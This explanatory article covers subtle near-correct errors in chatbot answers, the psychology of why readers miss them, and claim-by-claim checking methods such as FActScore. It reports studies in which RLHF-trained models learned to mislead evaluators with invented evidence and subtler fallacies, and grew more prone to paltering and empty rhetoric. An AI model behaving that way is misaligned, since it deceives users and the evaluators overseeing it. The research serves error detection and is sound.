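# Subtle errors between truth and fabrication in AI answers: how to find, classify and count them

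## What lies between a true answer and an invented one

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. People ask them about medicine, law, research and public services, and the answers are fluent and often include references, but some of what they say is false. The best-known failure is the *invented fact*, or fabrication, which is a statement about a source, event or person that does not exist. The *near-correct error* is harder to notice. It is a statement about something real that is wrong or misleading in a detail, in how strongly it makes a claim, or in what it leaves out.

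*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) reports both in a small test of four chatbots, which the research team ran and judged itself. The team asked Gemini about a made-up "AI & Democracy Summit" in Brussels in April 2025, and Gemini confirmed the event and listed its outcomes. They also asked ChatGPT how recent changes to Portugal's National Health Service affected patients. It described a new commitment regime for doctors as a direct benefit to patients and cited an article in support. The article exists, but it dates from 2021 and covers only measures for the service's managers and executives. A search for the summit finds nothing, but a search for the article finds it, so the second error is visible only to someone who opens the article and reads whom it applies to.

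*Hallucination* is the general term for false or unsupported model output. Researchers disagree on its exact definition, so a hallucination rate means little unless the definition used is also given.

### A constructed example

The drug, the trial and the answer below are all constructed. Suppose that the record on drug X is this:

> Researchers ran a trial of drug X in 2019 and published it in 2021. They enrolled 240 adults aged 65 to 80 with mild high blood pressure at two hospitals and followed them for 12 weeks. Blood pressure fell 4 mmHg (millimetres of mercury) more on X than on placebo. The trial excluded people with kidney disease, and the drug's label warns against giving them X. In a later non-randomised follow-up, patients who stayed on X had fewer strokes. One of three guideline panels recommends X as the first treatment to try.

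A chatbot with access to this record produces the following answer:

> A study published in 2019 showed that drug X lowers blood pressure in older people. It also prevents strokes. Experts recommend it as the first treatment. Anyone over 65 with high blood pressure can take it.

Four short sentences hold six kinds of near-correct error.

| Kind of error | Words at fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | "published in 2019" | "published in 2021" (the trial ran in 2019) |
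| Overstated finding | "lowers blood pressure in older people" | "lowered blood pressure in adults aged 65 to 80 with mild high blood pressure" |
| Causal overreach | "It also prevents strokes" | "In a later non-randomised follow-up, patients who stayed on X had fewer strokes, which does not establish that X was the reason" |
| False consensus | "Experts recommend it as the first treatment" | "One of three guideline panels recommends it as the first treatment" |
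| Dropped exception | "Anyone over 65 with high blood pressure can take it" | "People with kidney disease should not take it, and the trial did not include them" |
| Stripped context | "showed that drug X lowers blood pressure", with no size, duration or setting | Add "by 4 mmHg more than placebo over 12 weeks, in 240 patients at two hospitals" |

Nothing in the answer is invented. The study exists and found a fall in blood pressure, the patients in the follow-up had fewer strokes, and a panel of experts recommends X first. Someone who checked only whether these things exist would find no errors.

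The errors are of different kinds. The date is false, as a quick check of the journal shows. "Experts recommend it" is literally true, because the members of one panel are experts, but it misleads because a reader will take it to mean most experts. A single phrase can also contain more than one kind of error. For example, "anyone over 65" leaves out the warning about kidney disease and also applies the finding to people over 80 and to more severe cases.

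### Faithful to the source, or true of the world

A checker can compare an answer with the source it is based on or with the facts. *Faithfulness* is agreement with the source, even if the source is wrong, and *factual accuracy* is agreement with the facts, whatever the source contains.

Faithfulness and accuracy can each occur without the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, illustrates this with examples about the Olympic Games. In one, the user supplies a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars and asks where, according to the document, they took place. "Paris" is accurate but unfaithful. In another, a model whose training data end in September 2023 gives Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. This answer agrees with the training data but has been wrong since the summer of 2024. Similarly, if the journal later corrected the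 fall for drug X from 4 mmHg to 2, an answer that copied the old figure would be faithful but inaccurate, and a check against the original article would not catch the error.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, turned the distinction into two exact tests. Both treat an answer as a set of *claims*, the smallest parts that can be judged true or false on their own, and compare them with a reference text. An answer fails the faithfulness test if the reference does not support every claim. It fails the factual test if the reference contradicts any claim, or if any specific claim (a date, a name, a number) is untrue. The tests agree when an answer is simply right or wrong, but a correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference fails only the faithfulness test.

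The researchers had three small open models answer 300 questions each, and a human annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness. Seven language models, two of which had also written some of the answers, then judged the same answers twice, once with a prompt about faithfulness and once with a prompt about factual correctness. The human had labelled 499 answers correct. Across the three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of those 499 under the faithfulness prompt and 76 under the factual one, but the number of real errors it missed rose from 4 to 47. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 changed far less, from 84 wrongly flagged answers to 54. The number of "hallucinations" counted in identical answers can therefore vary widely with the prompt and the judge. The questions were in English with short reference answers, and the size of the effect may differ for long ones.

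Neither test detects all six kinds of error. With the date corrected, the first sentence of the constructed answer reads "A study published in 2021 showed that drug X lowers blood pressure in older people." This sentence passes the factual test because it contains no false date, name or number and nothing in the record directly contradicts it. It fails a strict faithfulness test because a trial in people aged 65 to 80 with mild high blood pressure does not support a claim about older people in general. Both tests miss the omission of the 12 weeks and the 4 mmHg because they check only the claims that the answer contains.

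Faithfulness is usually the right standard for a summary of a given document, as Valjakka and colleagues accept. An answer to an open question should be judged on factual accuracy. An answer with references should be judged on both, since a reference may not support the sentence that cites it and may also be out of date.

### How earlier classifications divide the field

Most classifications sort errors by what they conflict with. The oldest pair of terms in common use, *intrinsic* and *extrinsic*, comes from work on summarisation. Intrinsic errors contradict the source text, while extrinsic content is neither supported nor contradicted by it, so even a true sentence can be an extrinsic hallucination. Bang and colleagues keep the terms but define extrinsic output as output inconsistent with the model's training data, and they treat factual accuracy as separate from hallucination. Other surveys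 include factual accuracy, dividing hallucination into factuality errors, which are judged against the world, and faithfulness errors, which are judged against the prompt or a supplied text. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the number of overlapping schemes as a sign that researchers are still working out their categories, which seems a fair reading.

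*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, makes the closest earlier distinction to the one between near-correct and invented answers. It divides factuality errors into "factual inconsistency", which it describes as the most common kind, and "factual fabrication", depending on whether a credible source exists to check the statement against. This matches the near-correct/invented distinction only partly. A date that is two years off is an inconsistency, but so would be a false claim that drug X raises blood pressure, which is hardly near-correct. The survey's division also has no obvious place for a statement that is true but misleading.

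Some schemes come closer on single points. Oliveira and colleagues compile a long list of errors from the literature, including wrong dates and authors, misattributed sources, and speculation presented as certainty. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, treats hallucinations as only one kind of error. Its annotators mark any answer with phrases such as "many people believe" as a factual hallucination, a crude rule that catches some false claims of consensus. They also mark cautious answers as free of hallucination, which is lenient, since even "may prevent strokes" can overstate the evidence. Some datasets for training error detectors grade errors as subtle or evident, which describes how hard they are to see rather than what is wrong with them.

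### Careless speech

Lawyers and philosophers have also studied these errors. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) proposed the term *careless speech* for output that lacks appropriate care for truth, and defined it by both form and content.

In form, careless speech is text that a model generates in response to a factual prompt and that is presented to the user as authoritative, objective or factually correct. A factual prompt is any prompt that needs factual information to answer, so "What is the best way to cook a steak?" counts. The text need not explicitly claim authority. It meets this condition if an average user would reasonably take it as truthful, as they normally would when it makes factual claims without expressing doubt.

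On content, the text must have at least one of seven deficiencies:

- factual inaccuracies or inventions;
- unrepresentative sources, where the response relies mainly or only on one viewpoint or school of thought, especially on a topic with an established plurality of views;
- incompleteness, where the response is strictly correct but lacks context that a reader needs to interpret it;
- no signs of uncertainty, in words or in numbers;
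- no references to source material in support of factual claims;
- references not based on the text they refer to, such as a bibliography recombined from lists in the training data;
- inaccurate summaries of the texts referred to.

Several of the six kinds of near-correct error fit under these headings. False consensus comes from unrepresentative sources, stripped context and dropped exceptions are forms of incompleteness, and the stretched blood-pressure finding is an inaccurate summary. But careless speech is a broader category, because it also includes outright inventions and any response without references, even one that is entirely correct.

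Wachter and colleagues distinguish "careless speech" from "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech by someone who wants to be convincing and doesn't care whether what they say is true. They think Frankfurt's concept would describe a language model without any constraints fairly well. But providers use fine-tuning, human feedback and guardrails to push the output of current models toward truth, alongside other aims such as helpfulness and safety. Frankfurt's concept assumes a speaker whose only aim is to convince, so it doesn't fit a system designed partly for truth, even if that goal is pursued unevenly. Wachter and colleagues also distinguish their term from an earlier use of "careless speech" by the political theorist Hyvönen, who means noise intended to confuse people and halt democratic debate. Providers presumably have no such purpose. In Wachter and colleagues'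 account, the carelessness lies in the providers' design decisions, because a model has no intent.

The concept of careless speech is more useful for describing the problem than for counting cases. Its inventors concede that observers can justifiably disagree on whether a given output qualifies. They argue that subtle inaccuracies are a greater risk than obvious hallucinations because of the long-term harm to knowledge, but they do not measure that harm. They cite a legal author who had tried ChatGPT. It attributed a sentence about judges' duties to one model rule when the closest wording was in another, and it placed a comment on lawyers' technical competence in the wrong code. The author could not decide whether to call these missed details made-up facts or hallucinations.

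### A schema from scientists reading about their own papers

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) offers a more workable list of categories, developed in two phases with scientists at NASA's Langley Research Center who knew the right answers in advance. The system under study retrieved passages from a set of papers and passed them to Mixtral-8x7B, an open model small enough to run on local machines, with instructions to answer only from those passages.

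In the first phase, two scientists wrote 68 questions about nine of their own papers, in aeroacoustics and non-destructive testing, and commented on every answer. They and a model developer then gave each comment a short descriptive code. Both the scientists and the developer used 20 of the 49 distinct codes, while 15 came only from the scientists and 14 only from the developer. The whole team, which also included a third scientist and a specialist in human-computer interaction, merged the codes in three two-hour meetings into 20 error patterns in seven categories: incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misread questions, failures to synthesise several papers, formatting problems and system failures.

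In the second phase, ten other scientists each brought three of their own papers and twelve questions. They first criticised the answers freely, then reviewed them again using a 34-question inventory based on the schema. All seven categories reappeared in the free comments. All ten scientists found incorrect and incomplete answers without the inventory, but few noticed fabricated citation details before using it.

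The scientists initially used the code "misleading" but removed it when they merged the codes, reasoning that it describes a consequence of many different errors rather than an error itself. Using more specific codes helps whoever has to repair the answer. For example, marking "Experts recommend it" as "false consensus" instead of "misleading" lets them know to count the panels that recommend it. However, judging each defect separately does not establish the reader's overall impression, and some answers mislead through an accumulation of small problems.

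The team also separated correctness from completeness, which gives four combinations. The most important here is *correct but incomplete*. In one real example of stripped context, the system was asked how engineers had characterised some microphones before deployment. It correctly listed the four types of measurement but left out the calibration frequency, the equipment and the test conditions. The scientists judged that the answer would mislead a reader, because the performance figures depend on those conditions.

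Unlike the terms above, the schema groups a wrong journal, author or identifier in a reference to a real paper with references to papers that do not exist, and calls both hallucinations. The first is a *metadata error* and near-correct, and it needs a different repair from the second. The schema also has no separate entry for overstated findings, causal overreach or false consensus. Martin-Boyle and colleagues expect other fields to add categories, suggesting, for example, inappropriate generalisation from samples for the social sciences and errors about the rank of evidence for medicine. The categories should apply more widely than the counts, which are weak evidence of how often current systems make each error because the second phase involved only one modest model and ten scientists and engineers from a single institution.

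### What training rewards

A system that has the record on drug X in front of it may still produce the smoother version, partly because of how developers train and grade models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a student in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, and "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. This grading also favours specific answers, such as "September 30" in place of "Sometime in autumn", the paper's example. Most of the benchmarks that developers use to compare models score answers this way. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature* in May 2026, makes the same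 case against grading by accuracy alone.

Errors also arise earlier, when a model learns from a large body of text. That text contains half-truths, but Kalai and colleagues prove that the model would make some errors even without them. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the model's error rate after this stage should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the text. Wachter and colleagues add that models tend to favour frequent wording over rare wording, and therefore the common version of a story over the qualified one.

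Reinforcement learning from human feedback then adds a preference for confidence. Raters compare answers, and developers train the model toward the ones the raters prefer. According to *The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical paper that bases this claim on work from 2020 and not on new measurements, raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over an accurate, hedged one. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared responses before and after this training and found more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading people with true statements) afterwards.

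OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the 2025 paper, rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Abstaining can prevent guessed birthdays, but it would do little for drug X, where the record contains everything a correct answer needs and only the qualifying clauses are missing from the answer. The mathematical results cover plausible falsehoods, not true sentences that omit their conditions. The evidence about raters and paltering is more relevant to these omissions, but it is also much more limited.

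## Why readers miss errors that are almost right

Readers can check whether a source cited in a chatbot's answer exists by looking up its title, which takes seconds, and they judge whether a statement sounds right almost without trying. But to find out whether the source supports the statement, they have to open the source and read it.

Suppose the chatbot backs its claim about drug X with a trial in the "Iberian Journal of Hypertension", and neither the trial nor the journal exists. A reader who searches for the title finds nothing. The claim may still sound reasonable, but the reader now knows that the reference is false and has no article to read.

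The constructed answer includes the sentence "A study published in 2019 showed that drug X lowers blood pressure in older people." A reader who searches for the trial will find it. The article was published in 2021, but the trial ran in 2019, so a reader who notices the gap can easily explain it away. The statement sounds right because such drugs are meant to lower blood pressure. Readers have to open the article to learn that the participants were aged 65 to 80 and had mild high blood pressure. A dropped exception is even harder to catch. "Anyone over 65 with high blood pressure can take it" doesn't indicate that kidney disease matters, so the reader would have to search the label for a warning they have no reason to expect.

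Someone has to look up an invented reference to discover that it doesn't exist, but this takes little effort, and software can check thousands of references. If the paper exists but the answer gets something about it slightly wrong, finding the paper may make the error more convincing, because the reader feels they have checked the answer.

### The Moses illusion

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know it was Noah. Psychologists call this the *Moses illusion*, after an experiment that Erickson and Mattson published in 1981. The researchers warned participants that some questions would have something wrong with them and showed them an example. According to the psychologist Lisa Fazio's account in The Conversation, 80% still missed the error in the ark question, even though they later gave the right name when asked who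 took the animals.

The ark question misled an unusually large share of participants. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002), a doctoral thesis that tabulates two decades of these experiments, gives an average miss rate of 52% for the four distorted questions in Erickson and Mattson's first experiment. The rate fell to 27% when Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements for participants to judge. They also replaced a five-second screen display with a paper booklet, so the change of task may explain only part of the drop.

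A wrong name has to resemble the right one for readers to miss it. People don't fall for "How many animals of each kind did Nixon take on the Ark?" Reder and Kusbit proposed in 1991 that readers compare a sentence with what they remember and accept it if enough of it fits, a process known as *partial matching*. Moses is close enough to Noah because both are male leaders from the Bible. Readers need some of this tolerance because they rarely see a fact twice in exactly the same words.

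Reder and Kusbit reached this explanation by testing three others, as Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, recount:

- Readers might notice the wrong name and politely answer the question that the speaker meant. In that case, spotting the error should be easier than ignoring it. Participants were in fact faster and more accurate when their task was to answer the gist than when it was to catch distortions.
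- Readers might skip the wrong name. But participants spent, if anything, longer on that word when they missed the error than when they caught it.
- Readers might fail to recall the relevant fact. But studying the facts beforehand made participants quicker and more accurate at answering without making them better at catching distortions.

Near-correct errors in AI answers have the same structure. The year 2019 is connected to the trial of drug X, and experts do recommend the drug, so both phrases fit what a reader roughly remembers. This is only an analogy, because the psychologists planted one wrong word in a short question about common knowledge, whereas a chatbot's answer is longer and often concerns something the reader has never learned. A reader who doesn't know the topic can only judge whether a statement sounds plausible, which should make the error harder to catch.

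### Suspicion, time and effort

Kamas and colleagues examined whether telling readers to be more careful makes them better at distinguishing sound questions from distorted ones (*sensitivity*) or only readier to object (*bias*). The difference matters because a reviewer who flags every sentence will catch every error, but the flags won't show which sentences are wrong.

In their first experiment, students studied the relevant facts before answering. They missed 24% of the distorted questions when the key name had been in capitals ("NOAH took two animals of each kind"), 33% when the answer had been in capitals, and 29% when there had been no capitals. Students who saw the key name in capitals missed the fewest distorted questions, but they also rejected slightly more of the sound ones. On a sensitivity scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, students scored 0.90, 0.87 and 0.89 in the three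 conditions, with no reliable difference between them.

A more specific prompt worked better in a later experiment by the same team. Participants who first answered a question that brought out how the right and wrong terms differ missed 30% of the distortions, according to Büttner, against 41% after a question about what the terms have in common and 42% after an irrelevant one. This suggests that asking a checker "Is 2019 the year of the trial or of the publication?" is more useful than saying "Check the dates carefully."

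Extra time helps readers catch errors, but they still miss many. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, gave 100 people 20 multiple-choice trivia questions, half of them distorted. Participants first had five seconds to answer while holding a pattern of crosses in memory, and then answered again with no time limit. They got 20% of the distorted questions right at first and 36% after thinking, compared with 89% and 92% of the sound ones. They were less confident in their wrong answers to distorted questions than in their answers to sound ones, so a faint doubt about a sentence is worth following up.

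Smooth presentation also makes errors easier to miss. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, participants caught the Moses error more often when the question appeared in a font that was hard to read. With that font, they also gave fewer correct answers to an undistorted question, so making text harder to read is not much of a remedy. The experiments varied only the font, so they did not test whether a chatbot's polished sentences have the same effect, though that is a reasonable guess.

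### Readers who know better

Psychologists call it *knowledge neglect* when people have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. Vanderbilt University's *Fact or fake* (2020) describes an experiment in which Duke University students missed the error in 41% of distorted questions. The researchers counted only students who later showed that they knew the correct facts.

Fazio and her colleagues found that missed errors can also replace what people know. They gave participants fictional stories containing true and false facts. In one story, about a summer job at a planetarium, the narrator calls Saturn the largest planet. When later asked for the largest planet on a quiz, readers were less likely to name Jupiter and more likely to name Saturn. In one study, the researchers had tested participants' knowledge two weeks earlier. People picked up a false fact just as often whether or not it contradicted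 something they had known.

Two attempts to protect readers backfired. Listeners repeated more of the errors when the researchers slowed down an audio version to give them time to think. Readers also repeated more errors when the critical information was printed in red and they were told to attend to it. People absorbed fewer errors when asked to edit the story or to judge each sentence as they read it. But those who judged every sentence still caught only about 30% of the errors, though their prior knowledge should have allowed them to catch at least 70%.

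People miss fewer of these errors in their own field, but they still miss some. Cantor and Marsh (2017) studied this effect in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*. Fazio gives the example of biology graduate students, some of whom will try to answer "Water contains two atoms of helium and how many atoms of oxygen?" They do so less often than history students, and the pattern reverses for history questions.

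The frequency of errors also matters. *Memory and the Moses illusion* varied how common the distorted questions were, and participants were better at catching them when there were more of them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues are usually cited for the same effect in visual search, where people miss rare targets more often than common ones. Neither line of work used AI answers, but if the effect carries over, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as chatbots improve. For example, a reviewer might catch 70 of 100 errors in an older system's answers, and 10 of 20 in the same number of answers from a newer one. The newer answers would still be much safer, with 10 errors left instead of 30, but the reviewer would miss 50% of the errors instead of 30%.

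### Experiments with AI answers

Researchers have since directly studied how people judge language models' output. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model more accurate or only more convincing. This training method favours answers that raters prefer.

Their main task used passages of about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, each with a question and two possible answers. A model chose one answer and argued for it. The team hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had the passage available and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run tests on it. The table shows how often people approved wrong outputs on items that the model got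 wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward learned from judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, reward learned from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators' overall approval of the models' outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while the models' accuracy barely changed. The evaluators were not putting in less effort. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the models were trained, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

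The original model's arguments for wrong answers were often contradictory, for example starting with choice A and ending with B. After training, its arguments were more consistent, with selected quotes from the passage, more believable invented evidence and subtler causal fallacies. Evaluators could in principle have checked these arguments against the passage, but it was 3,700 words long and they had three minutes, too little time for most people to read it.

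These results are now more history than a measure of current chatbots, because the models were small ones from 2023 and the evaluators worked under tight limits. The researchers also found that models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the imperfect reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. Some of the persuasive arguments relied on made-up evidence, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of near-correct errors.

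#### Explanations and sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested how ordinary readers use explanations and source links. The researchers gave 308 adults in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no questions, each with an answer attributed to an AI system called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The researchers let participants open the sources but told them not to do their own searches.

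Participants agreed with 78% of Theta's wrong answers when it gave neither an explanation nor sources. Agreement rose to 83% with an explanation alone, fell to 68% with sources alone, and was 77% with both. Explanations also made participants more likely to accept correct answers, and so increased reliance on Theta whether it was right or wrong.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source reached the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this gap may come from differences between the people who clicked and those who didn't.

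Some explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes it about half. When explanations contradicted themselves in this way, agreement with wrong answers fell from 83% to 70%, so most people still accepted the wrong answer.

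Links can also reassure people who have not opened them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed participants chatbot responses with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. Participants trusted responses more when citations were present, even random ones, and less when they checked the citations. The experiment measured reported trust, not whether participants could find errors. Still, it shows why a near-correct error with a real reference is particularly hazardous, because the reference raises readers' trust before they have read it.

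#### Stated confidence

Developers could instead have a chatbot state how sure it is. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) compared several designs, including confidence labels, percentages and notes about sources, in an experiment with 5,151 people and questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. The indicators slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy people thought a response was, but this effect disappeared once people learned whether the response was correct. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever the indicator showed. Like Ding and colleagues, the team measured perceptions, not whether people detected errors.

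The team's interviews with eight users suggest why a confidence figure may not help much. Some took a percentage as the chance that the response was correct, others as the share of it that was accurate, and others as the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so she didn't need to. These readings can conflict when an answer is almost right, as with the sentence about drug X, which is wrong as a whole even though most of it is accurate and comes from a real source.

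Warren and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a response made people less likely to accept wrong answers but more likely to reject correct ones. Kamas and colleagues found a similar shift in bias with capital letters.

#### Experts

There is much less evidence on how experts judge AI answers. In the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, even scientists judging answers about their own papers overlooked some errors until they had a checklist. They always used the checklist on a second reading, so rereading alone may explain some of the improvement. In a small study by Oliveira and colleagues, evaluators relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser, and they missed wrong answers that were well formed. They also tended to blur separate criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency.

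None of these experiments directly compares how often people catch near-correct errors with how often they catch invented facts. The argument that people miss near-correct errors more often rests on what a look-up can reveal and on the psychology of partial matching. Both are good reasons, but nobody can yet use them to estimate the size of the difference.

### What a reviewer can do

A reviewer can avoid partial matching by keeping the answer's wording out of view while reading the source. They first turn each claim into a neutral question, such as "When did the journal publish the trial?" or "Who took part?", and write down what they find before comparing it with the chatbot's sentence. A reviewer who has just written "aged 65 to 80, mild high blood pressure" will see that "older people" is too broad, which they could miss if they only skimmed the article for mentions of older people. Questions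 drawn only from the answer can't reveal an omission, so the reviewer should add some of their own, such as "Who should not take this drug?"

Checking the claims in random order also helps the reviewer judge each one separately from the argument around it. Wen and colleagues found that consistent arguments made wrong answers more persuasive, and a claim read on its own lacks that support. Random order also spreads the effects of fatigue across the answer instead of concentrating them on the last claims. However, it makes contradictions between sentences harder to see, so the reviewer should finish by reading the whole answer in its original order. Both methods are inferences from the experiments above, which did not test them on AI answers.

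Neither method tells anyone how many errors the reviewer still misses. To measure that, a colleague can plant known errors in copies of the answers without telling the reviewer where they are. Suppose the colleague plants 20 and the reviewer finds 13:

- errors missed: 20 − 13 = 7
- miss rate: 7 ÷ 20 = 35%
- detection rate: 13 ÷ 20 = 65%

If the reviewer also finds 26 real errors in the same answers, dividing by the 0.65 detection rate for planted errors gives an estimated total of 40, which leaves about 14 undiscovered. This estimate is rough because it relies on only 20 planted errors. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 18% to 57%, which corresponds to a total of about 32 to 60 errors.

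The estimate holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. Invented journals are easy to spot and would make the reviewer look better than they are, so the colleague should plant near-correct errors, such as a trial date in place of a publication date or a missing warning about kidney disease. The colleague should also count false alarms. If the reviewer flags 10 of 200 sound claims, the false-alarm rate is 5%. If the miss rate falls while false alarms rise, the reviewer may only be objecting more readily.

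Planting errors also makes them more common, which probably makes them easier to catch. Planting 20 errors among 100 claims gives a far higher error rate than a reviewer would see in answers from a good system. Spreading the same 20 over 1,000 claims makes the test more like ordinary work, but the review takes much longer.

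## Splitting an answer into claims and checking each one

Chatbots often put several claims in one sentence, so a reviewer has to separate them before turning them into neutral questions. The first sentence about drug X gives a date, an effect and a group of people. The date is false, the effect is real and the group is too broad, so no single verdict fits the whole sentence. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's short biographies mixed supported and unsupported information.

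### The procedure

1. Split the answer into claims that each say one thing. Keep limiting or extending words, such as "may", "anyone" or "in older people", attached to what they modify, because near-correct errors often sit in those words.
2. Restore whatever each claim needs to stand alone. "It also prevents strokes" becomes "Drug X prevents strokes", and "last year" becomes a year.
3. Open the cited source, find the passage that bears on the claim and copy it word for word next to the claim.
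4. Label the claim as supported, partly supported, contradicted or not found.

The user's question can supply missing context in the second step. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers that quote guidelines, treats the question as context but never as evidence. If the user had asked about adults aged 65 to 80 with mild high blood pressure, "older people" in the reply would mean those adults, and a reviewer shouldn't mark it as too broad. The reviewer still couldn't use the question as evidence that the drug works.

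Finding the passage can take a while, because answers paraphrase. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which covers long reports written by AI research tools, tells its annotators to search for paraphrases of a sentence's key terms and to look for the sentence's citation in nearby sentences and the reference list. For "older people", a reviewer might search the article for "aged", "elderly" and "65". If nothing supports the claim, the reviewer should still record the closest passage, so a colleague can see what they considered.

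The definitions of the first two labels below come from *InsightRAG* (2026), a paper on AI-written literature surveys.

| Label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The source backs every material part of the claim | "Blood pressure fell on drug X" |
| Partly supported | The source backs only part of the claim, or the claim overstates it | "Experts recommend drug X as the first treatment" (one of three panels does) |
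| Contradicted | The source conflicts with at least one part of the claim | "The study was published in 2019" |
| Not found | The source neither backs the claim nor conflicts with it | "Drug X is cheaper than older drugs", if the answer had added that |

*InsightRAG* labels both contradicted claims and claims the source doesn't mention as "unsupported", but the two need different repairs. A contradicted claim needs correcting, while a claim the source doesn't mention may be true and need a different source. For borderline cases, *Verifiable by Construction* labels a claim contradicted if the source contradicts any part of it, even if it supports the rest. When two labels fit equally well, it chooses the one that gives the claim less credit.

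A source can also be real and accurately described but not support the claim it is cited for. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of Chinese legal research reports, therefore checks whether each cited source exists, whether the report describes it faithfully and whether it supports the claim beside it. An answer that described the drug X trial accurately but cited it for the claim about strokes would fail only the last check. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, adds the question of whether the source is adequate for the user's purpose, which depends on its date, its study design and the people it covers.

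### What to check first

When there isn't time to check every claim, the claims to check first are those that could harm someone who acts on them. In the drug X answer, that is "Anyone over 65 with high blood pressure can take it", even though the wrong date is much easier to verify.

After that, whether a claim is broader than its evidence deserves more attention than whether the evidence exists, at least in carefully written text. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes an attempt to match each of the 15 quantitative claims in a first draft to a word-for-word quotation from its source. Five failed, one because the source contradicted it and four because they were broader than the evidence. The writer had read the sources and was under no deadline. Fifteen claims are too few to give a reliable rate, but the same pattern is plausible for anyone who summarises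 from memory.

A claim's position and subject also help predict whether it is wrong. Min and colleagues found that claims late in a biography were wrong more often than early ones, and that ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. These figures are for 2023 models, and newer ones will make fewer errors overall. But a reviewer with no better information can reasonably start with obscure subjects and the end of the answer.

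### The automated version

FActScore made this procedure into a number. For one answer:

score = claims that the source supports ÷ all claims in the answer

A system's score is the average over its answers, leaving out prompts it declined to answer. Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people, and annotators compared each claim with Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity AI, which could search the web, 71.5%. The team also sorted 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims by type. In a third of them, one wrong word, date or name conflicted with a single Wikipedia sentence. For example, Perplexity called a baseball player Pitcher of the Year, but Wikipedia lists the player as Pitcher of the Week.

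Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the team automated it. One language model splits the text into claims, a search program retrieves Wikipedia passages for each claim, and another model labels the claim true or false. For each system, the best version of this method gave a score within two percentage points of the human one.

An automated score can be close to the real one even when many of its labels are wrong, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. A program that labelled claims at random would give every system about 50%, which is only 7.5 points from InstructGPT's real score, although about half of the labels would be wrong. An automated score can therefore rank systems well and still be a poor guide to which sentence to correct. When ChatGPT judged the claims, most of its mistakes were accepting claims that Wikipedia didn't support.

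The method also assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't conflict with itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates these assumptions. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come close to meeting them. The drug X answer doesn't, because the guideline panels disagree and the warning about kidney disease matters far more than the publication year.

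### One answer, several scores

The drug X answer can be split into seven claims:

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Researchers studied drug X | Supported |
| Their study was published in 2019 | Contradicted |
| Blood pressure fell on drug X | Supported |
| The finding holds for older people | Partly supported |
| Drug X prevents strokes | Partly supported |
| Experts recommend drug X as the first treatment | Partly supported |
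| Anyone over 65 with high blood pressure can take drug X | Contradicted |

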